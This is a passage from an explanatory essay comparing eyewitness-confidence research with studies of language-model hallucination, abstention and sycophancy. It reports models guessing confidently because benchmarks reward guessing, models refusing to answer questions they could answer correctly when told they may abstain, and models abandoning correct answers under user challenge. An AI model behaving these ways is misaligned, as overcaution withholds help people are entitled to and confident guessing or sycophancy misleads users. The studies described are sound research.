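Later reviews disagreed about how much the warning reduces correct identifications. Nancy Steblay's 1997 meta-analysis concluded that it prevented mistaken identifications with little loss of correct ones. In 2005 Steven Clark re-examined the research and found that it reduced correct identifications as well. By 2012 Clark had concluded that most lineup changes that protect innocent suspects also let some guilty ones escape. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern if the warning mainly raises a witness's threshold for choosing someone. A police force may still think the warning worthwhile, given what a wrongful conviction does to an innocent person, but it should expect to lose some correct identifications.

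### Offering witnesses a "don't know" button

The standard warning tells witnesses that "he isn't there" is an acceptable answer, but not that "I can't tell" is. Lawyers and psychologists had mostly assumed that witnesses knew they could say they couldn't tell, or that unsure witnesses would pick no one. Nathan Weber and Tim Perfect doubted both assumptions and described their tests of them in The Jury Expert (2013), a magazine for trial consultants. Warnick and Sanders had found benefits from a "don't know" option in 1980, but few researchers had followed up on their work.

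In Weber and Perfect's first experiment, 420 people watched a film of a crime and later saw a single photograph, a procedure police call a showup. The photograph showed the culprit half the time, and everyone was told that it might not. One group clicked "Yes" or "No", a second group also had a "Don't know" button, and a third typed an answer in their own words. Of the 139 people who typed, only 2%, or about three, wrote "don't know" or anything like it. Of the 140 people with the button, 19% used it. The people typing could have given the same answer, so leaving witnesses free to say they don't know is a poor substitute for explicitly offering them that option.

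The second experiment used six-person lineups and 439 witnesses. In both experiments, when witnesses made a decision, they were more accurate if they had the explicit option not to answer, whether they identified someone or said that the culprit was absent. Witnesses with the option also identified the guilty suspect as often as the others. In Weber and Perfect's explanation, some witnesses know their memory is too weak, but ordinary procedures push them into deciding anyway, and they are usually wrong.

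These results strongly support the view, with some reservations. In the first experiment, each group contained only about 70 people who saw the culprit, so a loss of several correct identifications in every hundred could easily have gone unnoticed. In the lineup experiment, the option reduced the number of witnesses who correctly rejected a lineup without the culprit, because some said "don't know" instead. Weber and Perfect consider this unimportant, since the innocent suspect escapes identification either way. But a firm rejection may help to clear a suspect, and a "don't know" is weaker evidence. Jonathan Vallano and Steve Charman, two psychologists who replied to the article, say it is still evidence, citing research in which witnesses said "don't know" more often when the suspect was innocent.

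In a replication by Charman and a student, the "don't know" option had again reduced mistaken identifications without reducing correct ones, even when the instructions strongly hinted that witnesses should choose someone. Charman and Vallano nevertheless warned against sweeping conclusions. Early studies had suggested that sequential lineups protected innocent suspects without any drawback, but later reviews found one. Their caution proved reasonable, since *Providing witnesses with an option to say 'I'm not sure'* (2021) found no such benefit in showups.

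Weber and Perfect give two reasons to offer witnesses a "don't know" option even when police already ask them how sure they are, as Wixted and Wells recommend. First, witnesses rate their confidence after deciding, when people have begun to notice evidence for their choice and play down evidence against it. Second, lawyers can dispute what "moderately confident" means, whereas a witness who says "don't know" has clearly made no identification.

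It seems to matter whether witnesses can decline at the start or only after choosing. *How should witnesses regulate the accuracy of their identification decisions* (2012) gives the full report of the lineup experiment, in which some witnesses had to choose first and could then withdraw their choice, while others could decline at first and had to give a definite decision only later. The two orders produced different patterns of response. Overall, a witness's first decision was stronger evidence of guilt when the witness was free to decline than when the witness had to choose.

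### How people decide what to leave out

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, explain how an option to decline can improve a report even when the underlying memory is unchanged. They score memory in two ways. Quantity is the share of all questions that a person answers correctly. Accuracy is the share of the person's answers that are correct, which for a language model would be selective accuracy. If five people were at the scene and a witness correctly names three, quantity is 60% and accuracy is 100%. If the witness also gives a wrong fourth name, quantity stays at 60% but accuracy falls to 75%. When people must answer every question, the two scores are always equal, so such a test cannot measure how well someone chooses what to leave out.

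In Koriat and Goldsmith's account, a person first retrieves a best candidate answer and then estimates the probability that it is right, a process they call monitoring. In a second process, control, the person gives the answer only if that probability meets a threshold, which is set by the rewards and penalties. A witness under oath has promised to tell the whole truth, which favors a lower threshold, and nothing but the truth, which favors a higher one.

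Koriat and Goldsmith's earlier experiments show how much the freedom to decline can matter. Eyewitness researchers had long advised police to let witnesses describe events freely before asking specific questions, because free descriptions contain fewer errors. But memory researchers knew that people are usually better at recognising the right answer than at recalling it. Koriat and Goldsmith noticed that the two kinds of test differed in more than one way. People recalling freely produced their own answers and could leave things out, while people in recognition tests chose among given answers and usually had to answer every question.

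They therefore tested all four combinations. When both groups could skip questions, recall and recognition were almost equally accurate. Compared with requiring an answer to every question, allowing people to skip raised accuracy by 61% to 89% for recall and by 15% to 38% for recognition. So in these experiments, free description was more accurate only because people could leave things out.

Incentives moved the threshold for answering, as the account predicts. Some people received a bonus for each right answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one. Others would lose all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer. The second group was considerably more accurate, and a quarter of its members made no errors, but it gave fewer right answers. Paying people for quantity has much less effect, because incentives can make people withhold doubtful memories but can seldom help them remember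 more.

The benefit also depends on how well people monitor their own memory. Many people are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a "don't know" option will not help them. Someone who cannot tell good memories from bad ones at all will withhold both equally often. Koriat and Goldsmith's account only partly fits lineups. Perfect and Weber could not fully predict their witnesses' decisions from the strength of the best candidate, which suggests that witnesses also rely on something else.

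People can also give a vaguer answer. A witness who is unsure whether a man was 34 or 38 can say he was in his thirties. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended their account to this choice and found early evidence that people make it strategically, balancing how informative an answer is against the risk of error. A test that accepts only exact answers cannot measure this ability in a model, just as a witness cannot give an approximate answer at a lineup.

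### Why language models guess

Language models often guess in a similar way. In November 2025, researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each model gave a different wrong answer, and none responded with "I don't know" or a request for more context. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compared such models to students who guess on a hard exam. They developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

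Kalai and colleagues begin with the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. They show that a model at this stage will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their argument uses a sorting task in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are false statements drawn at random. One can do this sorting with a language model by labeling a statement true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible false statements.

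If the model puts a false statement above the cutoff, it will generate that statement at least twice as often as the statement comes up in the sorting task. The reverse mistake, a true statement below the cutoff, also leads to falsehoods. Prediction training tends to make the total probability below the cutoff match the share of true text that belongs there. Since each true statement below the cutoff has a tiny probability, most of that total has to fall on false ones. Together these facts give a lower limit:

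rate of false output ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (two correction terms)

The first correction is small when false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and the second is small when the model is calibrated in the weak sense just described. Birthdays fit both conditions. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, and a model can't use patterns in the text to work out a date it has not seen. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear often.

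This limit applies to a model before developers train it further. A model that declined every question it could not answer would not be subject to it. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing is the best policy however unsure the model is.

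Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user, such as "I don't know", could score 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Others, such as GPQA, are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option, like Koriat and Goldsmith's compulsory recognition test.

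Two OpenAI models show how such scoring can favor the less reliable one. Both answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini now answered almost every question. Its share of correct answers rose by only about 6 percentage points while its share of wrong answers rose by about 56, so it had been right to decline most of those questions.

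GPT-5-mini's original result also counts against a strict version of the second view. The model declined nearly two thirds of the questions without being told it could, whereas hardly any of Weber and Perfect's witnesses declined unprompted. An explicit option is one way to get a model to abstain, but a developer can evidently also build in the tendency beforehand.

### Stating the penalty in the question

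Teachers have long discouraged guessing by taking off points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). The table shows this threshold for the penalties that Kalai and colleagues used.

| Penalty *L* | Answer only if more than | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
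|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% sure | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth giving when the penalty for an error is 3 points, but not when it is 9. Psychologists have tested people with this kind of scoring. In *No Special K!* (2007), volunteers answered questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, under a smaller or larger penalty for errors. The smaller penalty was a quarter of a point, which made an answer worth giving if it was more than 20% likely to be right. A blind guess among five options has exactly a 20% chance of being right, so guessing would neither gain nor lose points on average.

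A penalty for errors can affect a language model's decision to answer only if the model is told about it, and most tests that penalise errors don't mention the penalty beforehand. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which each question states how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. The same model can then decide whether to guess based on the penalty for a wrong answer. Developers could add these rubrics to the popular tests they already use. Kalai and colleagues prefer this to creating another specialised hallucination test, because developers could ignore a new test and keep competing on the others.

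The statement can describe a penalty for errors or an equivalent reward for abstaining. Adding *L* points to every outcome and dividing by 1 + *L* turns the scores into 1 for a right answer, *L*/(1 + *L*) for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. A penalty of 3 is therefore the same as 75% credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues used the reward wording in their main experiment because they found it easier to understand.

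They tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026. They also wanted to know whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which a model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. When told always to guess, the model instead chose the better of its two answers. Each cell below shows the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

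| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, errors cost 1 | Told to always guess, no penalty | Told the scoring, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

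Under ordinary scoring, shown in the first column of results, the safeguard lowers every model's score, so a developer who cares about rankings would leave it out. When the question includes the scoring rule, the safeguard helps all four models at every penalty. Including the rule also helps without the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for errors, it raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the safeguard alone helps more than the scoring rule alone. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, better monitoring helped these two models more than a clearer threshold did.

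The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, and would have done better by declining every question. A score below zero means that fewer than *L*/(1 + *L*) of a model's answers were right, which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The instructions implied that a model should answer only if its confidence was above these same thresholds, so a calibrated model that followed them would have stayed above both figures. Either the models' confidence was too high or they did not apply the threshold, and the score does not show which. Researchers have since begun to train models to follow such thresholds, as in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026).

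SimpleQA's creators kept questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the same models would probably do better on everyday questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit: people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model that handles stated penalties well must still judge the stakes for itself when someone asks about a drug dose or a pub quiz. The scoring also treats every reply as right, wrong or an abstention, so it has no category for a tentative answer such as "I would guess 1987".

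### Giving a model permission in the prompt

Developers who use another company's model usually cannot retrain it, but they can change its instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much instructions alone can affect whether a model answers, citing Koriat and Goldsmith's work as one inspiration. Their prompt asks the model for a confidence rating and tells it that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. It also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

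Whenever a model abstained, Zong and colleagues made it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. Perfect and Weber had done much the same with witnesses, who could decline at first but had to decide later. The table gives results for PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. "Simple permission" means an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

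| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 47% | 5% | 99% |
| | Simple permission | 29% | 78% | 88% | 47% |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 65% | 64% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 100% | 56% | 0% | 100% |
| | Simple permission | 70% | 68% | 47% | 84% |
| | I-CALM | 71% | 68% | 50% | 88% |
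| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96% | 32% | 5% | 100% |
| | Simple permission | 0.2% | 88% | 100% | 1% |
| | I-CALM | 45% | 49% | 69% | 81% |

Given only the question, the models answered nearly everything, as the second view predicts. When told they could abstain, they declined more often, but at very different rates. Gemini declined 30% of the questions, GPT-5 mini declined 71%, including more than half of those it would have got right, and Llama declined almost all of them. The instruction allowed abstention without specifying how unsure a model had to be. Weber and Perfect's button was just as vague, but only 19% of their witnesses used it.

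Asking for a confidence rating prevented much of this excessive caution. When Zong and colleagues removed the rating from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%. Removing the points instead raised coverage to 76%, and removing the principles raised it to 68%, but both changes increased the share of answers that were wrong. The full prompt also worked well on question sets other than PopQA. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, it separated wrong answers from right ones better than simpler versions that asked for confidence and stated points but left out the principles or the reward for abstaining.

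But the models were poor at following the stated points exactly. With 1 point for a right answer, a loss of 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure, yet GPT-5 mini's answers were right only 65% of the time. In another test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which lifts the threshold above 99%. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they instead offered 40 points for abstaining and kept 1 point for a right answer, the best policy was never to answer. The model abstained more often but still gave about two thirds of the right answers it could have given. GPT-5 mini thus responded more to a reward for abstaining than to a larger penalty, whereas Koriat and Goldsmith's volunteers responded strongly to the threat of losing their winnings.

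A developer could also leave the decision to a separate program that records the model's confidence in each answer and withholds answers below a cutoff. Zong and colleagues compared this method with I-CALM at equal coverage. The cutoff was slightly better for GPT-5 mini, with 68% of answers right against 65%, and slightly worse for Gemini, with 67% against 68%. The full prompt had a clear advantage only for Llama, the oldest of the three models, with 49% of answers right against 43%.

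## The view that confidence is shaped by what others say after the answer

Instructions and "don't know" buttons affect witnesses before they answer. The third view is about what happens afterwards, such as when a detective says "good", the witness learns that another witness picked the same man, or a prosecutor prepares the witness for trial. Gary Wells, Amy Bradfield Douglass, Elizabeth Loftus and others have argued that such events can make a hesitant, mistaken witness certain. Wells and Loftus compared memory to fingerprints and blood, which police take great care not to contaminate. On this view, police have to protect a witness's confidence from outside influence before anyone can use it as evidence.

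This is compatible with Wixted and Wells's claim that confidence is informative when police record it immediately after a fair test. But much of the confidence that courts hear about was expressed later. In 1972 and 1977, the US Supreme Court endorsed several signs of a reliable witness, including certainty, a good view of the culprit and close attention. Wells, Olson and Charman point out in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (2003) that one remark from a police officer can lead a witness to rate all three higher.

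### Praise for a wrong identification

In 1998 Wells and Bradfield showed 352 people security footage of a gunman entering a Target store, followed by five photographs. None of the photographs showed the gunman, so every identification was wrong. The experimenter then told some witnesses "Good. You identified the actual suspect", told others that the suspect was a different person in the lineup, and told the rest nothing. Soon afterwards the witnesses answered questions like those lawyers ask at trial.

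Witnesses who heard the praise remembered being more certain, having a better view and paying closer attention, and they were more willing to testify. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, quote the original conclusion that praise served to "manufacture credible witnesses from a pool of inaccurate witnesses".

The questions were about the witnesses' experience before they received feedback. Learning that the police agree with her can reasonably make a witness surer now, but it gives her no reason to remember having been surer earlier. The praise also could not have improved her view of the gunman, since everyone watched the same footage.

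Later experiments gave similar results. Douglass and Steblay (2006), in *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, combined 20 tests with more than 2,400 witnesses and found that praise had large effects on remembered certainty, view and attention. The effects were smaller for more objective questions, such as how long the culprit was in sight. A second meta-analysis, by Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014), covered about 7,000 people. The National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, which cites both reviews, reports effects of 0.98 standard deviations for certainty, 0.58 for view and 0.48 for attention. If answers follow bell curves of equal width, the average praised witness remembers being more certain than about 84% of witnesses who heard nothing, having a better view than 72% of them and paying closer attention than 68%.

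Praise especially increases the number of very confident witnesses, who are the most persuasive in court. *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015) reports that in the 2014 analysis, 29% of mistaken witnesses who had heard praise said they were at least 80% confident, compared with 6% of those who had heard no feedback.

Telling witnesses they picked the wrong person has a weaker and less consistent effect than praise. It lowered remembered certainty in the 1998 experiment, but Douglass and Steblay found its effects were smaller. Wells, Olson and Charman had 253 students watch a one-minute film of a man planting a bomb on a roof and then pick someone from a lineup that did not include him. Praise raised remembered confidence by 1.19 standard deviations. Disconfirming feedback ("the actual suspect was Number 3") produced a difference of only 0.13 standard deviations, which could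 easily have been due to chance.

The experimenter in that study also urged reluctant students to choose, so many of them were probably guessing. Properly run police lineups will have fewer witnesses like that, so the average effect of praise may be smaller. But Semmler, Brewer and Wells (2004), in *Effects of Postidentification Feedback on Eyewitness Identification and Nonidentification Confidence*, told witnesses clearly that the culprit might be absent, and confirming feedback still raised their confidence, even among those who had rejected the lineup.

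Praise also affects witnesses to real crimes. For *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* (2007), Wright and Skagerberg questioned 134 of them at a British police identification suite. Before the witnesses learned whether they had picked the suspect or a filler, several of their answers about their own memory differed between the two groups. Learning the result then changed their answers.

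### Why witnesses misremember how sure they were

Wells and Bradfield's explanation is that most witnesses never form a clear memory of how certain they were. When someone asks them later, they work out an answer from what they now know. A praised witness may reason that she must have had a good view, since she apparently picked the right man.

If feedback shapes witnesses' confidence because they have no earlier judgment to remember, those who have already considered their certainty should resist the effect. Wells and Bradfield tested this with 156 mistaken witnesses in *Distortions in Eyewitnesses' Recollections* (1999). Having witnesses think privately for three minutes about their confidence, view and attention before they heard any feedback largely removed the feedback's effect. Thinking about the same things afterward did not help.

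Wells and colleagues also predicted from this explanation that praise would have less effect two days after the lineup, because witnesses would have had time to form their own opinion, but the effect was just as large. Witnesses who heard praise after two days rated their earlier confidence at 71% on average, compared with 44% for those who heard nothing. When the praise and the questions came immediately after the lineup, the figures were 64% and 37%. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of delay, but it suggests that few witnesses assess their own certainty unless someone asks them to.

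*The Selective Cue Integration Framework* (Charman, Carlucci and colleagues, 2010) offers an account that also explains why criticism has so little effect. It proposes that a witness whose memory gives no clear answer looks for outside evidence to justify the choice. The witness gives criticism less weight than praise because criticism doesn't provide that justification. Witnesses may not be very careful about where the justification comes from. In *When Snitches Corroborate*, support from an informant with something to gain raised confidence as much as a confession by the suspect. However, criticism did lower confidence in that experiment, so witnesses do not always discount it.

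Most witnesses do not notice the effect. In the study by Wells and colleagues, 65% of praised witnesses denied that the feedback had influenced their stated confidence. Witnesses who heard praise were more confident than those who heard criticism by 26 percentage points among those who denied any influence, and by 29 points among those who admitted it. A lawyer who asks whether the officer's comment affected the witness will learn very little from the answer.

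### Mistaken witnesses gain more than accurate ones

In 2002 Bradfield, Wells and Elizabeth Olson found that praise raised the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones, and the 2014 meta-analysis found the same. Because the rise was unequal, it made it harder for a court to tell from confidence which witnesses were more likely to be right. Semmler and colleagues found a milder effect, in which praise made witnesses overconfident but left the correlation between confidence and accuracy unchanged. In their study, praise therefore damaged calibration more clearly than discrimination.

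Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, report much larger numbers. Their 1,565 participants watched a film of four football fans attacking another man and then viewed four six-person lineups, two with a culprit and two without. After each decision, regardless of whether it was right, they saw either "You did very well! This matches what most people answered" or "This is unexpected. Most people gave a different answer." They then rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. The table shows how many gave a rating above 70%.

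| Decision | After negative feedback | After positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the culprit | 39% | 60% |
| Identified an innocent suspect | 18% | 50% |
| Picked a filler | 11% | 35% |
| Correctly rejected the lineup | 18% | 46% |
| Wrongly rejected the lineup | 15% | 44% |

Positive feedback made high confidence about one and a half times as common among people who had identified the culprit, and nearly three times as common among those who had identified an innocent suspect. The number of highly confident suspect identifications rose from 277 to 484, but the share that were correct, which is the figure Wixted and Wells base their case on, fell from 87% to 77%.

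Bell and colleagues also estimated how often people recognised a face and how often they guessed. A guess is equally likely to land on any of the six faces, so the number of filler picks shows roughly how often people guessed. By this estimate, participants recognised the culprit in 30% of the lineups that contained him. For decisions based on recognition, high confidence was 72% as common after negative feedback as after positive feedback. It was only 24% as common for picks based on guessing, and 33% as common for rejections based on guessing. This fits the idea that people rely on outside opinion when their memory is weak.

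Every group in the experiment received feedback, so the results cannot show how much of the difference came from praise and how much from criticism. The feedback also concerned what other people had answered, which is weaker than a police officer telling the witness that they identified the suspect.

Praising witnesses after they make an identification can leave other people unable to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Smalarz and Wells (2014), in *Post-identification feedback to eyewitnesses impairs evaluators' abilities to discriminate*, filmed accurate and mistaken witnesses testifying and showed the films to other people. Viewers believed 70% of the accurate witnesses and 36% of the mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback, but about 63% of each group when the witnesses had been told "Good job".

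That result is the most alarming in this research, but it is not yet secure. Smalarz ran a similar experiment for a doctoral dissertation the following year and did not replicate the loss of discrimination. The simpler claim that praise makes witnesses more believable has better support. In *Does post-identification feedback affect evaluations of eyewitness testimony and identification procedures?* (2010), viewers rated praised witnesses as more accurate and confident than witnesses who had heard criticism or nothing.

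Cross-examination seems to do little to correct for the effects of praise. Lebensfeld and Smalarz had an interviewer ask praised witnesses whether the praise had affected their testimony, and challenge those who said no by describing the research. Most eventually admitted that it might have. But viewers who saw the cross-examination were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones than viewers who saw only the original testimony.

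### Protecting the first statement

Because the effect is hard to undo, psychologists have concentrated on preventing it. In *Eyewitness identification procedures* (1998), a subcommittee of the American Psychology-Law Society recommended that the officer running a lineup should not know who the suspect is and should record the witness's confidence at the time of the identification.

An officer who does not know who the suspect is cannot tell a witness that she chose correctly. Psychologists call this blind administration, and it also prevents less obvious signals. In 2016 Steve Charman and Vanessa Quiroz filmed volunteers running lineups and found that those who knew the suspect's identity were far more likely to smile when a witness picked him. Witnesses in those volunteers' lineups also identified innocent suspects more often and were more confident when they did. A small police force with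 no uninvolved officer available can "blind" the officer who runs the lineup, for example by having him put the photographs in shuffled folders so that he can't see which one the witness is looking at. Minnesota CLE, which trains lawyers, describes this method as having a similar effect. In a 2013 survey of 1,377 American police agencies, only 31% used double-blind lineups.

Blind administration delays feedback but cannot prevent it permanently. A witness may hear from another witness or see a news report, and anyone summoned to testify can guess that the police suspected the person she picked. Smalarz and Wells found in 2020 that just asking mistaken witnesses to testify raised their confidence. Preparing for trial has similar effects. In a 1981 experiment, mistaken witnesses told to rehearse for cross-examination became more confident than those who were not. In 1996 John Shaw and Kimberley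 McClure repeatedly questioned students about a staged interruption to a class, and the students grew more confident in their answers to the repeated questions but no more accurate.

Investigators must therefore record confidence before any of this happens. Wells and colleagues gave the example of the FBI, which in 2003 barred its agents from telling witnesses whom they had identified but did not ask for a confidence statement either. A witness could then learn the answer on the ride home, with no record of how sure she had been beforehand.

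Recording a witness's first statement may not protect the later testimony from the effects of feedback. Smalarz had some witnesses answer questions on video before they received feedback, and later showed these videos to some of the people judging their testimony. Neither step appeared to prevent or correct the effect of feedback on those judgements. This seems to conflict with the 1999 finding that three minutes of private thought helped, but that study measured witnesses' own memories, while Smalarz measured how believable they seemed. A court that has the first statement may do better to rely on it than to hope that jurors will use it to adjust for the later testimony. Even asking about confidence may affect it, because the witnesses in 1999 who thought about their confidence became somewhat surer without any feedback.

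The remaining safeguard is to test a witness's memory of a suspect only once, since each lineup makes the suspect's face more familiar. Feedback between tests can make the second even less reliable. Smalarz and Wells (2014), in *Confirming feedback following a mistaken identification impairs memory for the culprit*, studied 145 mistaken witnesses and found that praise could weaken their memory of the real culprit, so a second lineup may not reveal the mistake. Brewer, Sauer and colleagues (2021), in *Eyewitness identifications of multiple culprits*, also reported that telling witnesses they had been wrong about one culprit could make them worse at identifying another.

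Police cannot always follow the rule, since they may find a new suspect after the first lineup. A lineup with a different suspect is a new test, though feedback from the first may still affect it. But courts can avoid treating an identification at trial as independent confirmation when the witness has already seen the defendant in a lineup and can see who is sitting in the dock.

### What happens when a user challenges a model

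Users often give a language model feedback during a conversation by thanking it, questioning its answers and telling it what they believe. The model receives the whole conversation as input each time it replies, so these remarks can affect both its next answer and its confidence.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever view a user states. Ethan Perez and colleagues found that it grew with a model's size and with training on human ratings. Even the question "Are you sure?", which contains no new information, can make a model abandon a right answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates telling the model that it is wrong from suggesting another answer, which earlier experiments had mostly combined. On short factual questions, suggesting another answer had by far the greater effect. Challenges without a suggested answer turned some right answers into wrong ones, and neither these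 challenges nor simply asking again corrected wrong answers.

A user cannot find out whether an answer is right by asking "Are you sure?", because a model may change a right answer or keep a wrong one. A good response to a challenge depends on whether the original answer was right, so the benchmark in *Certainty robustness* (2026) measures both whether models keep right answers and whether they correct wrong ones.

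### Confidence in a first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how advice affected a model's confidence. They mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, and asked it to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave the model advice from a fictional second language model with a stated accuracy, such as 70%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The researchers also varied whether this prompt showed the model its first answer or "xx" in its place.

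The researchers estimated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, adjusted to match its accuracy, and compared it with Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine a prior belief with new evidence. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%. If the adviser agrees, it should rise to 90%. The table shows how many percentage points the model's confidence in its first answer was above or below the correct level.

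| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agreed with the first answer | +5 | +9 |
| Disagreed with the first answer | −30 | +9 |

The model was almost perfectly calibrated when its answer was hidden and it received no advice. Seeing its own answer made it overconfident by 21 points, although the answer gave it no new evidence. The model was not simply copying the answer it saw. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one, the model changed it 75% of the time, compared with 9% when it saw its own answer.

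Disagreement had too much influence. When the first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreement raised it 1.1 times as much. In the example above, a fall 2.58 times the correct size would take the model from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch to the other answer. When the adviser disagreed, the model switched in 85% of cases if its first answer was hidden, but in only 39% if that answer was visible.

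The underconfidence in the study's title therefore appeared only when the model could not see its earlier answer. When the answer stayed visible, as it does in an ordinary chat, the two biases worked against each other, and the model ended up slightly too confident even after the adviser disagreed. GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model were also more likely to keep an answer they could see, and they also gave too much weight to disagreement. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

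### When models learn whether they were right

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) used another kind of feedback. Six open models from the Gemma and Llama families worked through a series of word pairs. For some pairs the model received both words, and for others it had to supply the second. Later in the same conversation, it had to say where each second word had come from and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. In half the runs, it was told after each answer whether it had been right.

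This feedback was truthful and contained no praise, criticism or pressure to change an answer, but the link between confidence and correctness reversed when the models received it. Daily results, by contrast, are thought to make weather forecasters' confidence more accurate. Without feedback, the models were on average 0.06 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and with feedback they were 0.06 points less confident. Both differences are tiny on a six-point scale, so it is fairer to conclude that confidence was almost useless as a guide to correctness in both conditions than that feedback made a useful guide unreliable.

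The change was larger in Llama 3.3 70B. In the shorter runs, feedback made the model better at telling the two sources apart, but after feedback its right answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones only 34% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was partly because its confidence differed between the two kinds of word. For words that the user had supplied, however, its confidence became more closely linked to its accuracy. A developer who pools different kinds of question can miss this, as lineup researchers did when they pooled witnesses who chose someone with witnesses who did not.

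The feedback in this experiment was also about earlier answers, while the confidence ratings were for later ones. The experiment is therefore closer to Brewer and colleagues' work on witnesses who view several lineups than to Wells and Bradfield's experiment, in which praise changed how witnesses remembered a decision they had already made.

### How models differ from praised witnesses

Witnesses and models both treat others' opinions as evidence about their own answers, and both can become surer without learning anything new. Praise strongly inflates a witness's confidence, while criticism often has little effect. Many models, by contrast, give way to criticism more readily than they gain confidence from praise. However, agreement from another model is only a rough substitute for praise, and when Gemma could see its first answer, its confidence after agreement was usually above 90%, which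 left little room for it to rise.

The tasks differ too. Wells and Bradfield's witnesses could not change their identification after the feedback, only their account of it, whereas a model can replace its answer. Kumaran and colleagues also measured the model's current confidence rather than asking it to recall how sure it had been. For a closer comparison, a developer could praise a model's wrong answer and then ask how confident the model had been when it gave that answer.

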